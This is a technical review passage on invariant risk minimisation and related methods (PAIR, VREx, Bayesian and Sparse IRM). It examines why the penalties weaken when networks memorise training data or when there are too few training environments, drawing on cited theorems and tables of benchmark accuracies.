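PAIR's loss weights depend on the current gradients, so it can follow paths that no fixed weight produces and reach non-convex parts of the curve. On Colored MNIST, it gave the penalties high weights after pretraining while keeping some weight on the average loss, and later shifted more weight to the penalties.

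The table gives test accuracies from *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, averaged over ten runs. The modified problem is the image version of the two-bit example in which IRMv1 selects the wrong predictor. A predictor that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy on the standard problem and 90% on the modified one.

| Method | Standard Colored MNIST | Modified Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
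| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| VREx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| IRMX with fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |

PAIR's lead over a tuned VREx is less than one percentage point on both problems, about the size of the variation between runs. Its clearer advantage is that it needs less tuning. IRMX did not outperform PAIR even when the search covered penalty weights from 1 to 10¹². However, after pretraining, PAIR used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, while the other methods used Adam by default, so adaptive weights may not explain the whole difference. The final settings for all methods were also chosen using validation data with the same distribution as the test environment, which a real application would not have.

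On six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring distribution shifts, PAIR had the best average rank of nine methods, at 2.17, compared with 4.50 for ERM, 7.00 for VREx and 7.67 for IRMv1. Its largest gain over ERM was on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, where worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 75.2%, although IRMX with fixed weights already reached 74.3%. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, worst-region accuracy was 35.5% for PAIR and 32.3% for ERM. IRMX ranged from 13.1% to 34.4% across a small grid of fixed weights, so its worst result was 19.2 points below ERM and its best was only 2.1 points above.

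PAIR did worse than ERM on two of the six datasets, iWildCam and RxRx1. On these two, the feature extractor was frozen after the ERM phase to save memory, so the penalties could change only the final classifier, not the features learned with ERM.

PAIR still requires the user to set the preferences, and its default values are a rule of thumb. Small-batch estimates of the IRMv1 penalty are sometimes negative, and these must be corrected because the optimiser cannot accept negative values. PAIR also cannot compensate for a poor set of objectives. When *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* combined IRMv1 with CLOvE, a penalty based on how well calibrated the model is, the average accuracy over the two Colored MNIST problems was 72.0% with fixed weights and 70.4% with PAIR.

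### Starting from richer features

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) proposed another remedy, which is to build a diverse set of features before the penalty takes effect, so that the result depends less on the number of pretraining epochs. Raising the penalty early would then be less risky, because the network would already have an invariant feature to select.

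A network that starts out invariant can lose that invariance during training. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* tests this with a "perfect" initialisation, a network trained on greyscale digits and therefore reliant on shape, which is then trained on coloured digits with a penalty weight of 100,000. On one version of the problem, IRMv1 and IRMX with fixed weights lost the invariance, while VREx and PAIR kept it.

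The VREx result is hard to interpret because its gradient is close to zero when the losses are equal, so a network that starts with shape may stay there simply because the updates are small. The test shows that VREx can keep a good model, but not that it could find one from an ordinary initialisation. Richer features also don't change the threshold on β. Below that threshold, the objective still favours colour, so enough further training would probably make the network use colour again.

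### A rule for setting the weight

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, replace the variance in VREx with its square root, the standard deviation, and derive a rule for the weight. Their objective is:

average loss + λ × standard deviation of the losses.

The rule treats the n training environments as a random sample from all the environments the model might meet. With enough training environments, the average loss over all the environments the model might meet falls below this objective with a probability of about Φ(λ√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 97.5% requires a λ of 1.96/√n, which is about 1.13 for three training environments.

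The standard deviation also behaves differently near the invariant solution. In the example with colour errors of 0.1 and 0.2, a predictor that uses colour on a fraction p of the images has an average loss of 0.25 − 0.10p and a standard deviation of 0.05p. The reduction in average loss and the penalty are both proportional to p, so the penalty does not shrink relative to the reduction as p falls. The best p is therefore exactly zero if λ is above 2, and 1 if λ is below 2.

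With two environments, the rule gives a λ of about 1.39, which is below this threshold, so the model would use colour alone. With colour errors of 0.14 and 0.16, λ would have to exceed 10 to prevent this. The rule limits the average loss over environments like those in training, which is a weaker goal than protecting against a correlation that reverses. It also lowers λ as the number of environments grows.

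Xie and colleagues tested the rule on PACS, training on three of its four domains and measuring accuracy on the worst of the four. Average accuracy was 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points higher than with ERM, depending on which domain they left out. Standard deviations between repetitions were about 0.6 to 2.4 points. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, they found no consistent improvement. The scores are the best that each run reached in 5,000 iterations, so they do not show where training would have ended.

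The same experiments confirm that simply choosing a large weight is risky. When the painting domain was left out, raising the weight from 1 to 100 reduced IRM's accuracy from 87.3% to 72.6% and VREx's from 87.2% to 84.2%.

Xie and colleagues also trained networks on Colored MNIST to have the same loss in both environments, first at a target of 0.5 and later at 5,000. The networks ignored shape and predicted from colour, in the usual direction at first and in the opposite direction later. If the loss was the usual cross-entropy, the first target helps explain the result, because a shape-only predictor cannot get below about 0.56 with a quarter of the labels flipped. Equal losses alone therefore do not identify the invariant feature. The average loss is still needed to favour the best predictor among those with equal losses, even though it pulls the model towards colour when the penalty is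 weak.

### Learning the weight during training

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) learn the penalty weight during training. They treat it as a Lagrange multiplier, a variable that measures how strongly a constraint should count in an optimisation problem. A small second network takes the main model's parameters as input and outputs the weight. Training alternates between updating the main model to lower the sum of the loss and the weighted penalty, and updating the second network to raise the weighted penalty. The aim is a balance in which the main model performs as well as it can under the strongest penalty the second network can set.

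The method comes in two forms, one with the squared-gradient penalty of IRMv1 and one that uses the absolute size of the gradient. Wang, Lai and Zhong repeated each experiment ten times on seven datasets. With the squared penalty, the learned weight improved on ordinary IRM in all five tasks where they could compare the two:

| Task | IRM | IRM with a learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, mean accuracy | 86.7% | 89.0% |
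| Smiling faces (CelebA), mean accuracy | 76.3% | 77.9% |
| Land cover, mean accuracy | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Income, mean accuracy | 82.6% | 83.7% |
| House prices, mean squared error | 0.459 | 0.355 |

These tables contain no ERM results, so they do not show how far either version of IRM was from collapse. The paper also reports accuracies above 95% on a dataset called Colored MNIST, but that task is to recognise all ten digits on coloured backgrounds, without the flipped labels and reversed colours of the usual test.

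Learning the weight still requires a schedule. On the simulated data, the second network starts to act only at epoch 2,001, after an initial annealing phase. The user must still choose when that phase ends, along with the second network's design and learning rate.

It is also unclear what stops the weight at a useful value. In many constrained problems, the multiplier rises while the model violates the constraint and falls once the model satisfies it by some margin. Here the penalty is never negative, so the second network's objective favours raising the weight and never lowering it. Wang, Lai and Zhong prove that their algorithm converges if the length of step k is 1/kᵖ, with p greater than 1. Steps that shrink this fast add up to a finite distance, so the parameters must settle even if they have not reached the intended balance. With p = 2, for example, neither network's parameters can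 move more than about 1.64 units from where they started.

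## Why does the penalty stop working once a network fits every training example?

A large network can memorise the training set instead of relying only on colour or shape. Fitting every training example correctly is called interpolation. A network that interpolates has almost no loss in any training environment, so both penalties almost vanish, even if the network relies on colour for new images. Raising the penalty weight does not help, because the interpolating network's penalty is no larger than the shape-only predictor's. Its loss is also much lower, because the shape-only predictor gets a quarter of the training labels wrong.

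### A shortcut plus memorised exceptions

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes how a network can reach zero training error and still depend on a shortcut. In its example, a network learning to tell cows from camels labels mostly green images as cows and mostly beige ones as camels, and memorises the few training images that break this rule. Lopez-Paz offers this as a hypothesis about why such networks fail on unusual backgrounds.

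On Colored MNIST, a network of this kind would predict from colour and memorise the images with misleading colours, which make up 20% of one training environment and 10% of the other. Without memorisation, these percentages would be its error rates, and both penalties depend on the difference between them. Once the network has memorised the misleading images, its error rate is zero in both environments, so there is no difference. It has not memorised any test images, so it still predicts those from colour.

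### How fast the penalties shrink

Let the labels be −1 and +1, and let the *margin* m of an example be its label times the model's output. A positive margin means a correct prediction, and a larger one means more confidence. The logistic loss of the example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is close to e⁻ᵐ when m is large.

The dummy multiplier w in IRMv1 changes the margin to wm. The slope of the loss with respect to w, at w = 1, is −m/(1 + eᵐ), or about −m·e⁻ᵐ. If every example has the same margin, these formulas also give the average loss and the gradient in each environment:

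| Margin m | Loss | Size of the gradient | IRMv1 penalty per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.238 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.033 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 0.0000002 |

The VREx penalty is exactly zero here because the environments have equal losses. If the margin were 10 in one environment and 9 in the other, the losses would be 0.000045 and 0.000123, and their variance would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. With squared loss, a network whose outputs equal the labels has exactly zero loss and zero gradient on every example.

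A very large λ can make even these small numbers matter. With λ at 100,000 and a margin of 10 in two environments, the weighted IRMv1 penalty is about 0.04, while the losses add up to 0.00009. However, the easiest way to reduce this penalty is to increase the margins further. The size of the gradient peaks at a margin of about 1.3, and beyond that point larger margins reduce both the penalty and the loss. At a margin of 20, the weighted penalty is below 10⁻⁹.

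The shape-only predictor's penalty is small because its correct and incorrect predictions contribute to the gradient with opposite signs, and at the right level of confidence they cancel. An interpolating model has no incorrect predictions on the training set to cancel the correct ones, so its gradient can approach zero only if its margins grow.

VREx also ends up acting much like ERM. With margins of 10 and 9 and β at 10,000, its gradient gives the two environments weights of 0.61 and 1.39. Both are positive, so each step still follows the gradients that reduce the two losses.

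Lin, Dong and colleagues prove in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that, if the loss cannot be negative, any model with zero loss in every training environment solves the full IRM problem, because its classifier cannot be improved in any of them. Such a model also minimises IRMv1 and VREx, whether or not it uses spurious features.

The logistic loss approaches zero without reaching it. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) covers this case. It proves that if the training losses add up to at most δ, the squared gradient in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the gradient changes with w. In the example with a margin of 10, L is 25 and the bound is about 0.0045, while the actual value is 0.0000002. The bound is loose, but it also applies to networks that fit the data well without interpolating.

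Lin and colleagues checked the effect by training networks on Colored MNIST with ERM and measuring the IRM penalty without applying it. By the end of training the penalty had fallen to almost zero, yet changing the colour still affected the predictions for 60% to 70% of test images. The penalty approached zero sooner in larger networks and with less data.

### Wald and colleagues' theorem

Some models that fit every training example might still ignore the spurious feature, and a better method might find one. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that for certain problems where the data has more dimensions than examples, no method can reliably find a linear classifier that does both.

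In their model, each label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the input is:

x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise.

The vector μ_c is the core, or invariant, signal, and μ_s is the spurious signal, at right angles to μ_c. The noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all d dimensions. The number θ, between −1 and 1, sets the strength and direction of the spurious correlation. It is 1 in the first training environment and takes another value in the second.

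A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where w is its weight vector. Its *robust error* is its error rate at the worst possible value of θ. If w overlaps at least as much with μ_s as with μ_c, the spurious signal cancels or outweighs the core signal at θ = −1, so the robust error is at least 50%.

Wald and colleagues count a classifier as interpolating if it gets every training example right by at least a small margin, γ, measured relative to the size of w and of the noise. They allow any positive γ up to 1/(4√N), where N is the total number of examples. For any such γ, and with more than 65 examples in each environment, they show that there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension for which three claims hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

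1. Invariance is attainable. A two-stage algorithm finds a classifier whose robust error is below any chosen target.
2. Interpolation is attainable. The average of y·x over the training examples is a classifier that separates the data with a margin above 1/(4√N).
3. Interpolation precludes invariance. If the directions of μ_c and μ_s are random, any classifier learned from the data that separates it with margin γ has a robust error of at least 50%.

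A classifier that points exactly along μ_c is invariant, and it also interpolates if the target error is low enough. But no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from the many other classifiers that, in so many dimensions, fit the training data with similar or larger margins.

The proof of the third claim has two steps. The first shows that the only part of w that matters is a combination of the training examples. The data contains no information about the directions in which the rest of w lies, and a random direction in a high-dimensional space has almost no overlap with μ_c or μ_s.

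The second step writes w as a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and a coefficient. In high dimensions the noise vectors are nearly at right angles, so the margin of each example depends mostly on its own coefficient. To fit the first environment, the coefficients of its examples must therefore add up to a clearly positive number. If θ is 1 there and 0 in the second environment, this sum determines how much w relies on μ_s, and an invariant classifier would need it to be zero. With N₁ and N₂ examples in the two environments, and r_s and r_c as the lengths of μ_s and μ_c, the ratio of spurious to core overlap is at least roughly:

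(r_s²/r_c²) · N₁γ/√N₂.

Once this exceeds 1, the robust error is at least 50%.

The theorem applies to problems whose signal strengths and dimension are chosen to suit a given γ, so it does not show that every interpolating classifier fails on every problem. A smaller γ generally requires a spurious signal that is stronger relative to the core signal. The two signals can be of similar strength if N₂ is at most N₁²γ²/288, but even at the largest allowed γ, this requires the first environment to have at least about 4,600 times as many examples as the second. The constants in such proofs are often far from tight, so the effect may occur under much milder conditions. Wald and colleagues expect the result to extend to non-linear models, but they have not proved it.

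### Invariance methods in high dimensions

The theorem applies to IRM or VREx only if the method ends up interpolating. Wald and colleagues tested this on simulated data from their model, with 800 examples at θ = 1, 100 at θ = 0, and a spurious signal twice as long as the core signal. They trained linear models with ERM and five invariance methods: IRMv1; VREx; GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst environment; and MMD and CORAL, which make feature distributions similar across environments. They increased the number of dimensions, adjusting the noise accordingly, and repeated each experiment with 15 random seeds.

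In low dimensions, the invariance methods were much more accurate than ERM at the worst θ. Above roughly 100 dimensions, the models began to interpolate and this advantage shrank. Eventually all five methods reached perfect training accuracy and about the same robust accuracy as ERM, with IRMv1 almost identical to it. The two-stage algorithm did not interpolate, and it learned robust classifiers as the dimension grew.

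A further proof by Wald and colleagues helps explain why IRMv1 came so close. It assumes a linear model, data that the model can separate, a loss such as the logistic loss, and a small amount of weight decay. As the weight decay goes to zero, the direction of the IRMv1 solution approaches that of the *maximum-margin classifier*, which separates the data with the largest possible margin. Earlier work had shown that ERM approaches the same classifier under these conditions, so the two methods have the same limit, which is ERM collapse in the strict sense. The proof covers the minimisers of the objective, not the path of gradient descent, but in the simulation IRMv1 without weight decay also came very close to the maximum-margin classifier.

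Wald and colleagues found a similar pattern on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, usually the matching one. They passed 4,795 training images through a fixed, pretrained network, turned its output into 50 to 2,500 random features, and trained a linear classifier on them. They added a fairness penalty called MinDiff, meant to equalise the rate of missed waterbirds on the two backgrounds. The penalty narrowed the gap when there were few features but had no effect from about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit every training image. MinDiff differs from the IRM and VREx penalties, so this result suggests that the problem is not specific to them.

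### Less data and wider networks

Neural networks on Colored MNIST show a gradual version of the same effect. Lin and colleagues trained a network with 390 units per hidden layer on different numbers of images. The table shows test accuracies, and its last column is for an ERM network trained on images without the spurious colour.

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | VREx | ERM without the colour cue |
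|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 72.5% |
| 20,000 | 13.6% | 58.7% | 63.4% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 18.2% | 35.6% | 43.2% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 26.2% | 32.6% | 64.2% |

IRMv1's lead over ERM shrinks from 57 percentage points with 50,000 images to five with 5,000. The values in the last column fall much less, so most of IRMv1's decline does not come from having too few images to learn the digits.

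Width has a similar effect. In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained networks of different widths on 50,000 images. IRMv1's accuracy fell from 68.5% with 160 units per layer to 60.2% with 640. On 20,000 images, the drop between the same two widths was about 27 points. Very small networks also did poorly, with 59.8% at 64 units, so reducing the width helps only up to a point.

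Most of these networks probably did not fit every training example. IRMv1 reached 86.4% training accuracy on 10,000 images with the usual weight decay. When Lin and colleagues removed the weight decay, training accuracy rose to 95.2% and test accuracy fell from 35.6% to 21.8%, close to ERM's 18.2%. The penalty therefore seems to weaken before the network has memorised every example, and to have almost no effect once memorisation is nearly complete.

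### Early stopping and weight decay

If memorisation is the cause, the simplest remedy is to prevent it by stopping training early or using more weight decay. Lin and colleagues tried both with IRMv1 on 10,000 images:

| Weight decay | Early stopping | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 95.2% | 21.8% |
| 0.001 | No | 86.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.001 | Yes | 84.2% | 41.9% |
| 0.01 | No | 65.3% | 49.8% |
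| 0.01 | Yes | 63.6% | 50.7% |
| 0.1 | No | 50.5% | 50.4% |

Early stopping raised test accuracy by about six points at the usual weight decay. Stronger weight decay brought it to about 50%, chance level for two classes. These networks relied less on colour, but preventing memorisation was not enough for them to learn to classify the test images by shape.

A small model is another way to limit memorisation. *RELand* (2023), which describes a system for estimating landmine risk, uses IRM with a deliberately small network that selects its input features once rather than at each stage.

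### Applying the penalty in a second stage

The two-stage algorithm of Wald and colleagues allows the model to memorise at first but applies the invariance constraint to data that the model has not seen. It works as follows:

1. Split the data from each environment in half.
2. On the first half, train a separate linear classifier for each environment.
3. On the second half, learn two numbers, v₁ and v₂, for combining the outputs of these classifiers. The combined classifier must have the same average output on positive examples in both environments.

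The last stage has only two numbers to adjust, v₁ and v₂, so it cannot satisfy the constraint by memorising. With unlimited data, the constraint requires v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0. If θ is 1 and −0.5, v₁ must be half of v₂, and the spurious parts of the two classifiers cancel. In the simulated problem, where θ is 1 and 0, v₁ must be zero. The ideal combination then uses only the classifier from the environment with 100 examples and gives no weight to the one from the environment with 800, which removes the spurious signal but discards most of the data.

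On Waterbirds, adding the fairness penalty in the second stage reduced the gap in missed waterbirds by only 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. Both stages used the whole training set, because splitting it would have left too few examples to estimate the gap. The improvement therefore came from having just two numbers to learn, and the result does not test the benefit of held-out data.

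### Bayesian IRM

Lin and colleagues propose Bayesian IRM as a remedy, which replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. The distribution also reflects how uncertain the fit is, which matters because a small sample can make a single fitted classifier look better than it is.

The network's main layers turn each image into features. Given these features, the method estimates one distribution of classifiers from the pooled data and one for each environment from that environment's data alone. The penalty measures how much better an environment's own distribution predicts that environment's labels than the pooled one does. The penalty is positive if the features include colour, because the best classifier then differs between environments, but the distributions should be nearly the same if the features contain only shape.

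Calculating these distributions exactly would be too slow, so Lin and colleagues approximate them with Gaussians. They obtain each environment's distribution by taking a single gradient step from the pooled one. They use the same random draws for both distributions, so most of the sampling noise cancels when they compare them. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for the small Colored MNIST network and 1.1 times as long for ResNet-18, a standard image network.

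When trained on 50,000 Colored MNIST images, Bayesian IRM was 70.0% accurate on the test environment, only slightly better than VREx. With 5,000, it still reached 60.0%, compared with 32.6% for VREx. With 10,000, its training and test accuracies were almost the same (66.7% and 66.4%), as one would expect from a model that relies on shape.

Lin and colleagues prove that the Bayesian penalty goes to zero for invariant features as data grows, but this does not guarantee that the penalty stays positive when the network memorises. If the main layers turned every training image into its label, the classifiers for all environments would be nearly the same, and the penalty would also be close to zero. The experiments suggest that the method makes this less likely, but the theory does not rule it out.

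### Sparse IRM

Zhou and colleagues limit how much of the network the model can use. They reason from a linear model whose inputs include invariant, spurious and noise features. If there are more features than training examples, the model can generally fit every label exactly. Using all the features then gives an IRMv1 objective of zero, which the invariant features alone cannot beat. If the spurious and noise features alone outnumber the examples, a model can reach zero without any invariant feature. These results hold no matter how the environments differ.

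Sparse IRM adds a mask that turns parts of the network on or off, with a limit K on the number that can be on. To train the mask together with the weights, the method gives each part a probability of being on and requires the probabilities to add up to at most K. When K is small, the network cannot use enough noise to memorise the labels, so it has to use features that predict many examples at once. The invariance penalty then penalises reliance on spurious ones.

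For the linear model, Zhou and colleagues state a theorem that the invariant features have the lowest objective if K equals the number of such features and the number of examples exceeds a constant plus a multiple of log d, where d is the number of features. Doubling the number of features would therefore require only a fixed number of extra examples. A later paper, *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, describes its result as "the first correct non-asymptotic analysis" of sparsity in this method, which implies that the earlier proof contains an error. In practice, the user would not know what K should be, although Zhou and colleagues found that the results were not sensitive to it.

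In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on 50,000 Colored MNIST images, Sparse IRM with the IRMv1 penalty became more accurate as the network grew, reaching 73.6% at 640 units per layer, compared with 74.5% for an ERM network trained without the colour cue. ERM with the same kind of mask reached only 23.5%, so sparsity alone did little. They also trained a second network to predict colour from the features each model had learned. It was 89% accurate with the features from ordinary IRM and 50%, or chance level, with those from Sparse IRM.

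They also compared the methods on ResNet-18, which has more than ten million parameters. ColoredObject places objects on coloured backgrounds, and CifarMnist combines a photograph, the invariant feature, with a handwritten digit, the spurious one. The table gives test accuracies.

| Method | ColoredObject | CifarMnist |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6% | 39.5% |
| IRMv1 | 72.5% | 51.3% |
| VREx | 73.8% | 50.1% |
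| Bayesian IRM | 78.1% | 59.3% |
| Sparse IRM with the IRMv1 penalty | 87.4% | 63.9% |
| Sparse IRM with the VREx penalty | 80.3% | 62.7% |
| ERM without the spurious feature | 87.9% | 83.7% |

Sparse IRM performs nearly as well as a network that never saw the spurious feature on ColoredObject, but trails such a network by about 20 points on CifarMnist. Ordinary IRMv1 and VREx also did clearly better than ERM on both datasets, so a large network does not collapse just because it can memorise the training data. Yong Lin and Tong Zhang co-wrote both the Bayesian and the sparse paper, and the two papers use many of the same datasets, so tests by other teams would strengthen the evidence.

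### Large pretrained networks

Recent results for pretrained language models mostly come from settings where memorisation is unlikely. Grunenwald and colleagues, for example, trained a linear layer with only 768 inputs, on top of a frozen language model, on tens of thousands of texts. When the shortcut was reversed, IRM did better than ERM by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points in all nine combinations of three datasets and three ways of creating a shortcut. Few features and many examples also favoured the invariance methods in the simulation by Wald and colleagues.

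Fine-tuning the whole language model would give it far more capacity to memorise. Grunenwald and colleagues did not test this, but they warn that such a model may satisfy the penalty without generalising better. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) states that IRM, VREx and related methods were designed mainly for classifying images or tabular data, and that nobody had adapted them to text generation with LoRA, a common technique that fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Whether the penalties would vanish in that setting probably depends on how closely the model fits its fine-tuning data, which depends on how many weights are added and how many passes are made through the data.

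Pretrained models may also fail because they lose knowledge from pretraining. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), which studies the image and text model CLIP, warns that simply forcing its features to be the same across domains can erase this knowledge. The result may not carry over to IRM or VREx, because the analysis uses DANN, which trains features so that a second network cannot tell which domain they came from.

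Lopez-Paz acknowledges that the evidence for IRM over ERM has been limited, and he gives two explanations other than memorisation. He says that a single label contains very little information for learning an invariant mechanism, and that IRMv1 only approximates the full IRM problem. If he is right, preventing interpolation would remove only one of several obstacles.

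## Why do few training environments make the collapse worse?

With too few training environments, IRM can produce a model that relies on spurious features, even when unlimited data makes memorisation impossible. The IRM constraint compares features only across the training environments, and some combinations of spurious features relate to the label in the same way in all of them. Each additional environment rules out some of these combinations.

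### A spurious feature that passes the invariance test

Rosenfeld and colleagues study the problem in a model with unlimited data. The label y is 1 or −1. The invariant features are Gaussian, with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment. There are d_e spurious features, which are also Gaussian, with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e². Both μ_e and σ_e² change between environments.

Suppose there are two spurious dimensions and two training environments. In environment A, the mean μ_e is (1, 0) and the variance is 1. In environment B, the mean is (0, 1) and the variance is 2. The first dimension predicts the label only in A and the second only in B, so neither alone passes the invariance test.

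A weighted sum of the two features can satisfy IRM's constraint. If a Gaussian feature has mean y·m and variance v, the best classifier multiplies it by 2m/v, and IRM requires this coefficient to be the same in every environment. The weights p = (1, 2)/√5 make it the same in A and B. The table also includes a possible third environment, C, with mean (1, 1) and variance 1.

| Environment | Mean of the weighted sum | Variance | Best coefficient |
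|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.447 | 1 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.894 | 2 | 0.894 |
| C | 1.342 | 1 | 2.683 |

The mean and the variance are both twice as large in B as in A, so the best coefficient is the same in both. Wang and colleagues describe the same possibility in their model, where different features' responses to the environment can cancel out when the features are combined.

Now add one invariant feature with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, and test the model in an environment where the spurious mean is (−1, −1) and the variance is 1. The accuracies follow from the Gaussian distributions:

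| Features used | Environment A | Environment B | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Weighted spurious sum | 67.3% | 73.6% | 9.0% |
| Both | 74.9% | 79.0% | 30.1% |

A predictor that uses both features satisfies the IRM constraint in training environments A and B and is more accurate in each than a predictor that uses only the invariant feature, so IRM selects it. In the test environment, the weighted sum of the features is negatively correlated with the label, so the predictor does worse than guessing.

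Adding C to the training environments makes the weighted sum fail the invariance test, because its best coefficient in C is three times as large as in A and B. No other nonzero weights on the two spurious dimensions pass in all three environments. Passing in A and B requires the second weight to be twice the first. Passing in C as well requires the two weights to add up to the first, so both must be zero.

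### The linear theorem

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for E training environments. It applies when the input is a linear mixture of the features and the representation Φ is linear too:

- If E is greater than d_e, and the environments meet two non-degeneracy conditions, any representation that passes the IRM test with a non-zero classifier uses only invariant features. The optimal invariant predictor is then the best solution.
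- If E is at most d_e, and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features passes the test. With its best classifier, it has a lower loss and a lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor.

Each environment adds one equation, p·μ_e = k·σ_e², where k is the same number for every environment. The vector p has d_e weights, so a solution exists as long as there are no more equations than weights. When there are more equations than weights, they generally have no solution except zero.

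With 100 spurious dimensions and three environments, the spurious part of such a representation can have 98 dimensions. Only one of these needs to predict the label in training. The other 97 can be orthogonal to all three training means, so the best classifier gives them zero weight in every training environment. With a single environment, every representation satisfies the constraint, so it has no effect.

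Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can pass the test with enough spurious information to have a lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor, even if it uses no invariant features. When the two labels are equally common and p has length 1, this happens in every environment where k·σ_e exceeds the length of μ_c divided by σ_c. In the example, k is 0.447 and the threshold is 0.5. The value of k·σ_e is below the threshold in A, at 0.447, and above it in B, at 0.632, which agrees with the accuracies in the table.

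Raising λ cannot correct this failure, because the spurious representation has zero penalty and a lower loss. The same is true in the two-bit problem where IRMv1 selects the wrong predictor.

VREx has a similar weakness, though not always for the same features. In the example, the predictor that uses both features has different losses in A and B, so VREx would penalise it. If both environments had variance 1, however, the sum of the features weighted by (1, 1)/√2 would have the same distribution in each, and VREx would not penalise a predictor that used it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their theorems to VREx and several related methods.

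One of the two non-degeneracy conditions can hold only with at least d_e + 2 environments. It requires a ratio of means and variances to take at least two different values across environments. With exactly d_e + 1 environments whose means are in general position, the ratio is the same for all of them.

With d_e + 1 training environments, a feature that sums invariant and spurious parts can still pass the invariance test. For example, if environment C had variance 4 instead of 1, the sum of 1.25 times the invariant feature, 0.31 times the first spurious dimension and 0.46 times the second would have the same best coefficient, 1, in all three environments. Its accuracy would be between 75% and 80% in training but about 46% in the test environment. The theorem's threshold can therefore be off by one environment.

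The theorem also covers only linear models. For non-linear ones, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a model can have a penalty close to zero and still behave like an ERM model on new data, even with many training environments.

### The simulation

The theorem states only that IRM's solution uses spurious features when environments are few, not that it matches ERM's. To see what happens in practice, Rosenfeld and colleagues ran a simulation with three invariant and six spurious dimensions, randomly drawn spurious means, and two equally likely labels. The invariant features allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, while the spurious features allowed 99.8% on data like the training data, so a model that ignored the spurious features would have been much less accurate in training.

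The experiment ran IRM five times, with new environments and training data each time but the same invariant features. It then tested each model on new environments drawn from the same distribution, and again after reversing the sign of the spurious means.

With up to six training environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM. Both did well when the spurious correlation kept its direction in the test data and failed badly when it reversed. With more than six, IRM did far better than ERM on the reversed data and performed about as well as the optimal invariant predictor.

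With exactly six environments, IRM sometimes found the invariant solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest this is because the spurious solution with the lower loss is then a single point, which an optimiser can easily miss. With fewer environments, the spurious solutions form a larger space.

The recovery also depended on careful tuning, which IRM needed to avoid collapse in this simulation. Rosenfeld and colleagues eventually found a single combination of λ and learning rate that worked reasonably well in all five runs. With enough environments, the invariant predictor is the best solution, but training may still fail to find it. With too few, better optimisation would only lead more reliably to a solution that uses spurious features.

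### How many environments other methods need

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a result of this kind for linear regression. If the input has d dimensions and the representation has rank r (it retains r independent directions), invariance across about d − r + d/r training environments implies invariance across all environments. The training environments must also be in "linear general position", which limits how redundant they can be.

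This count depends on the size of the input, while the one from Rosenfeld and colleagues depends only on the number of spurious dimensions. The difference is large for images. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 inputs, so a representation of rank 10 would need more than 850 environments, even if only a few spurious features varied. Rosenfeld and colleagues also point out that the earlier theorem does not show which rank the IRM objective will select.

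VREx is based on the principle of equalising losses across environments, for which Krueger and colleagues prove a different requirement in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. They assume a linear causal model in which the inputs include all the direct causes of the label, and each environment sets one input to a constant. If the environments include three different constants for every input, a predictor with the same squared error in every environment must have the true causal weights.

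Three constants are necessary because the error is a quadratic function of the constant the input is set to. Suppose the label equals one input plus noise of variance 1, and a predictor wrongly gives that input a weight of 0.5. The error is 1.25 whether the input is set to 1 or −1, so these two environments would not reveal the mistake. With the input set to 2, the error is 2. A quadratic can take the same value at most twice, so three different constants cannot all give the same error if the weight is wrong.

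Having several classes can reduce the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) describes a method that finds the spurious directions from the average features of each class in each environment. With k classes, E environments provide up to (E − 1)·k independent differences between environments in these averages, and the method needs at least as many differences as there are spurious dimensions.

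The table applies these rules to a problem with 10 invariant and 100 spurious dimensions. The assumptions differ, so the numbers show only how the requirements grow.

| Result | Rule | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM | More than d_e | 101 |
| Arjovsky and colleagues, IRM with rank 10 | d − r + d/r | 111 |
| *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, equal losses | 3 per input | 330 |
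| *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, 10 classes | d_e/k, rounded up, plus 1 | 11 |

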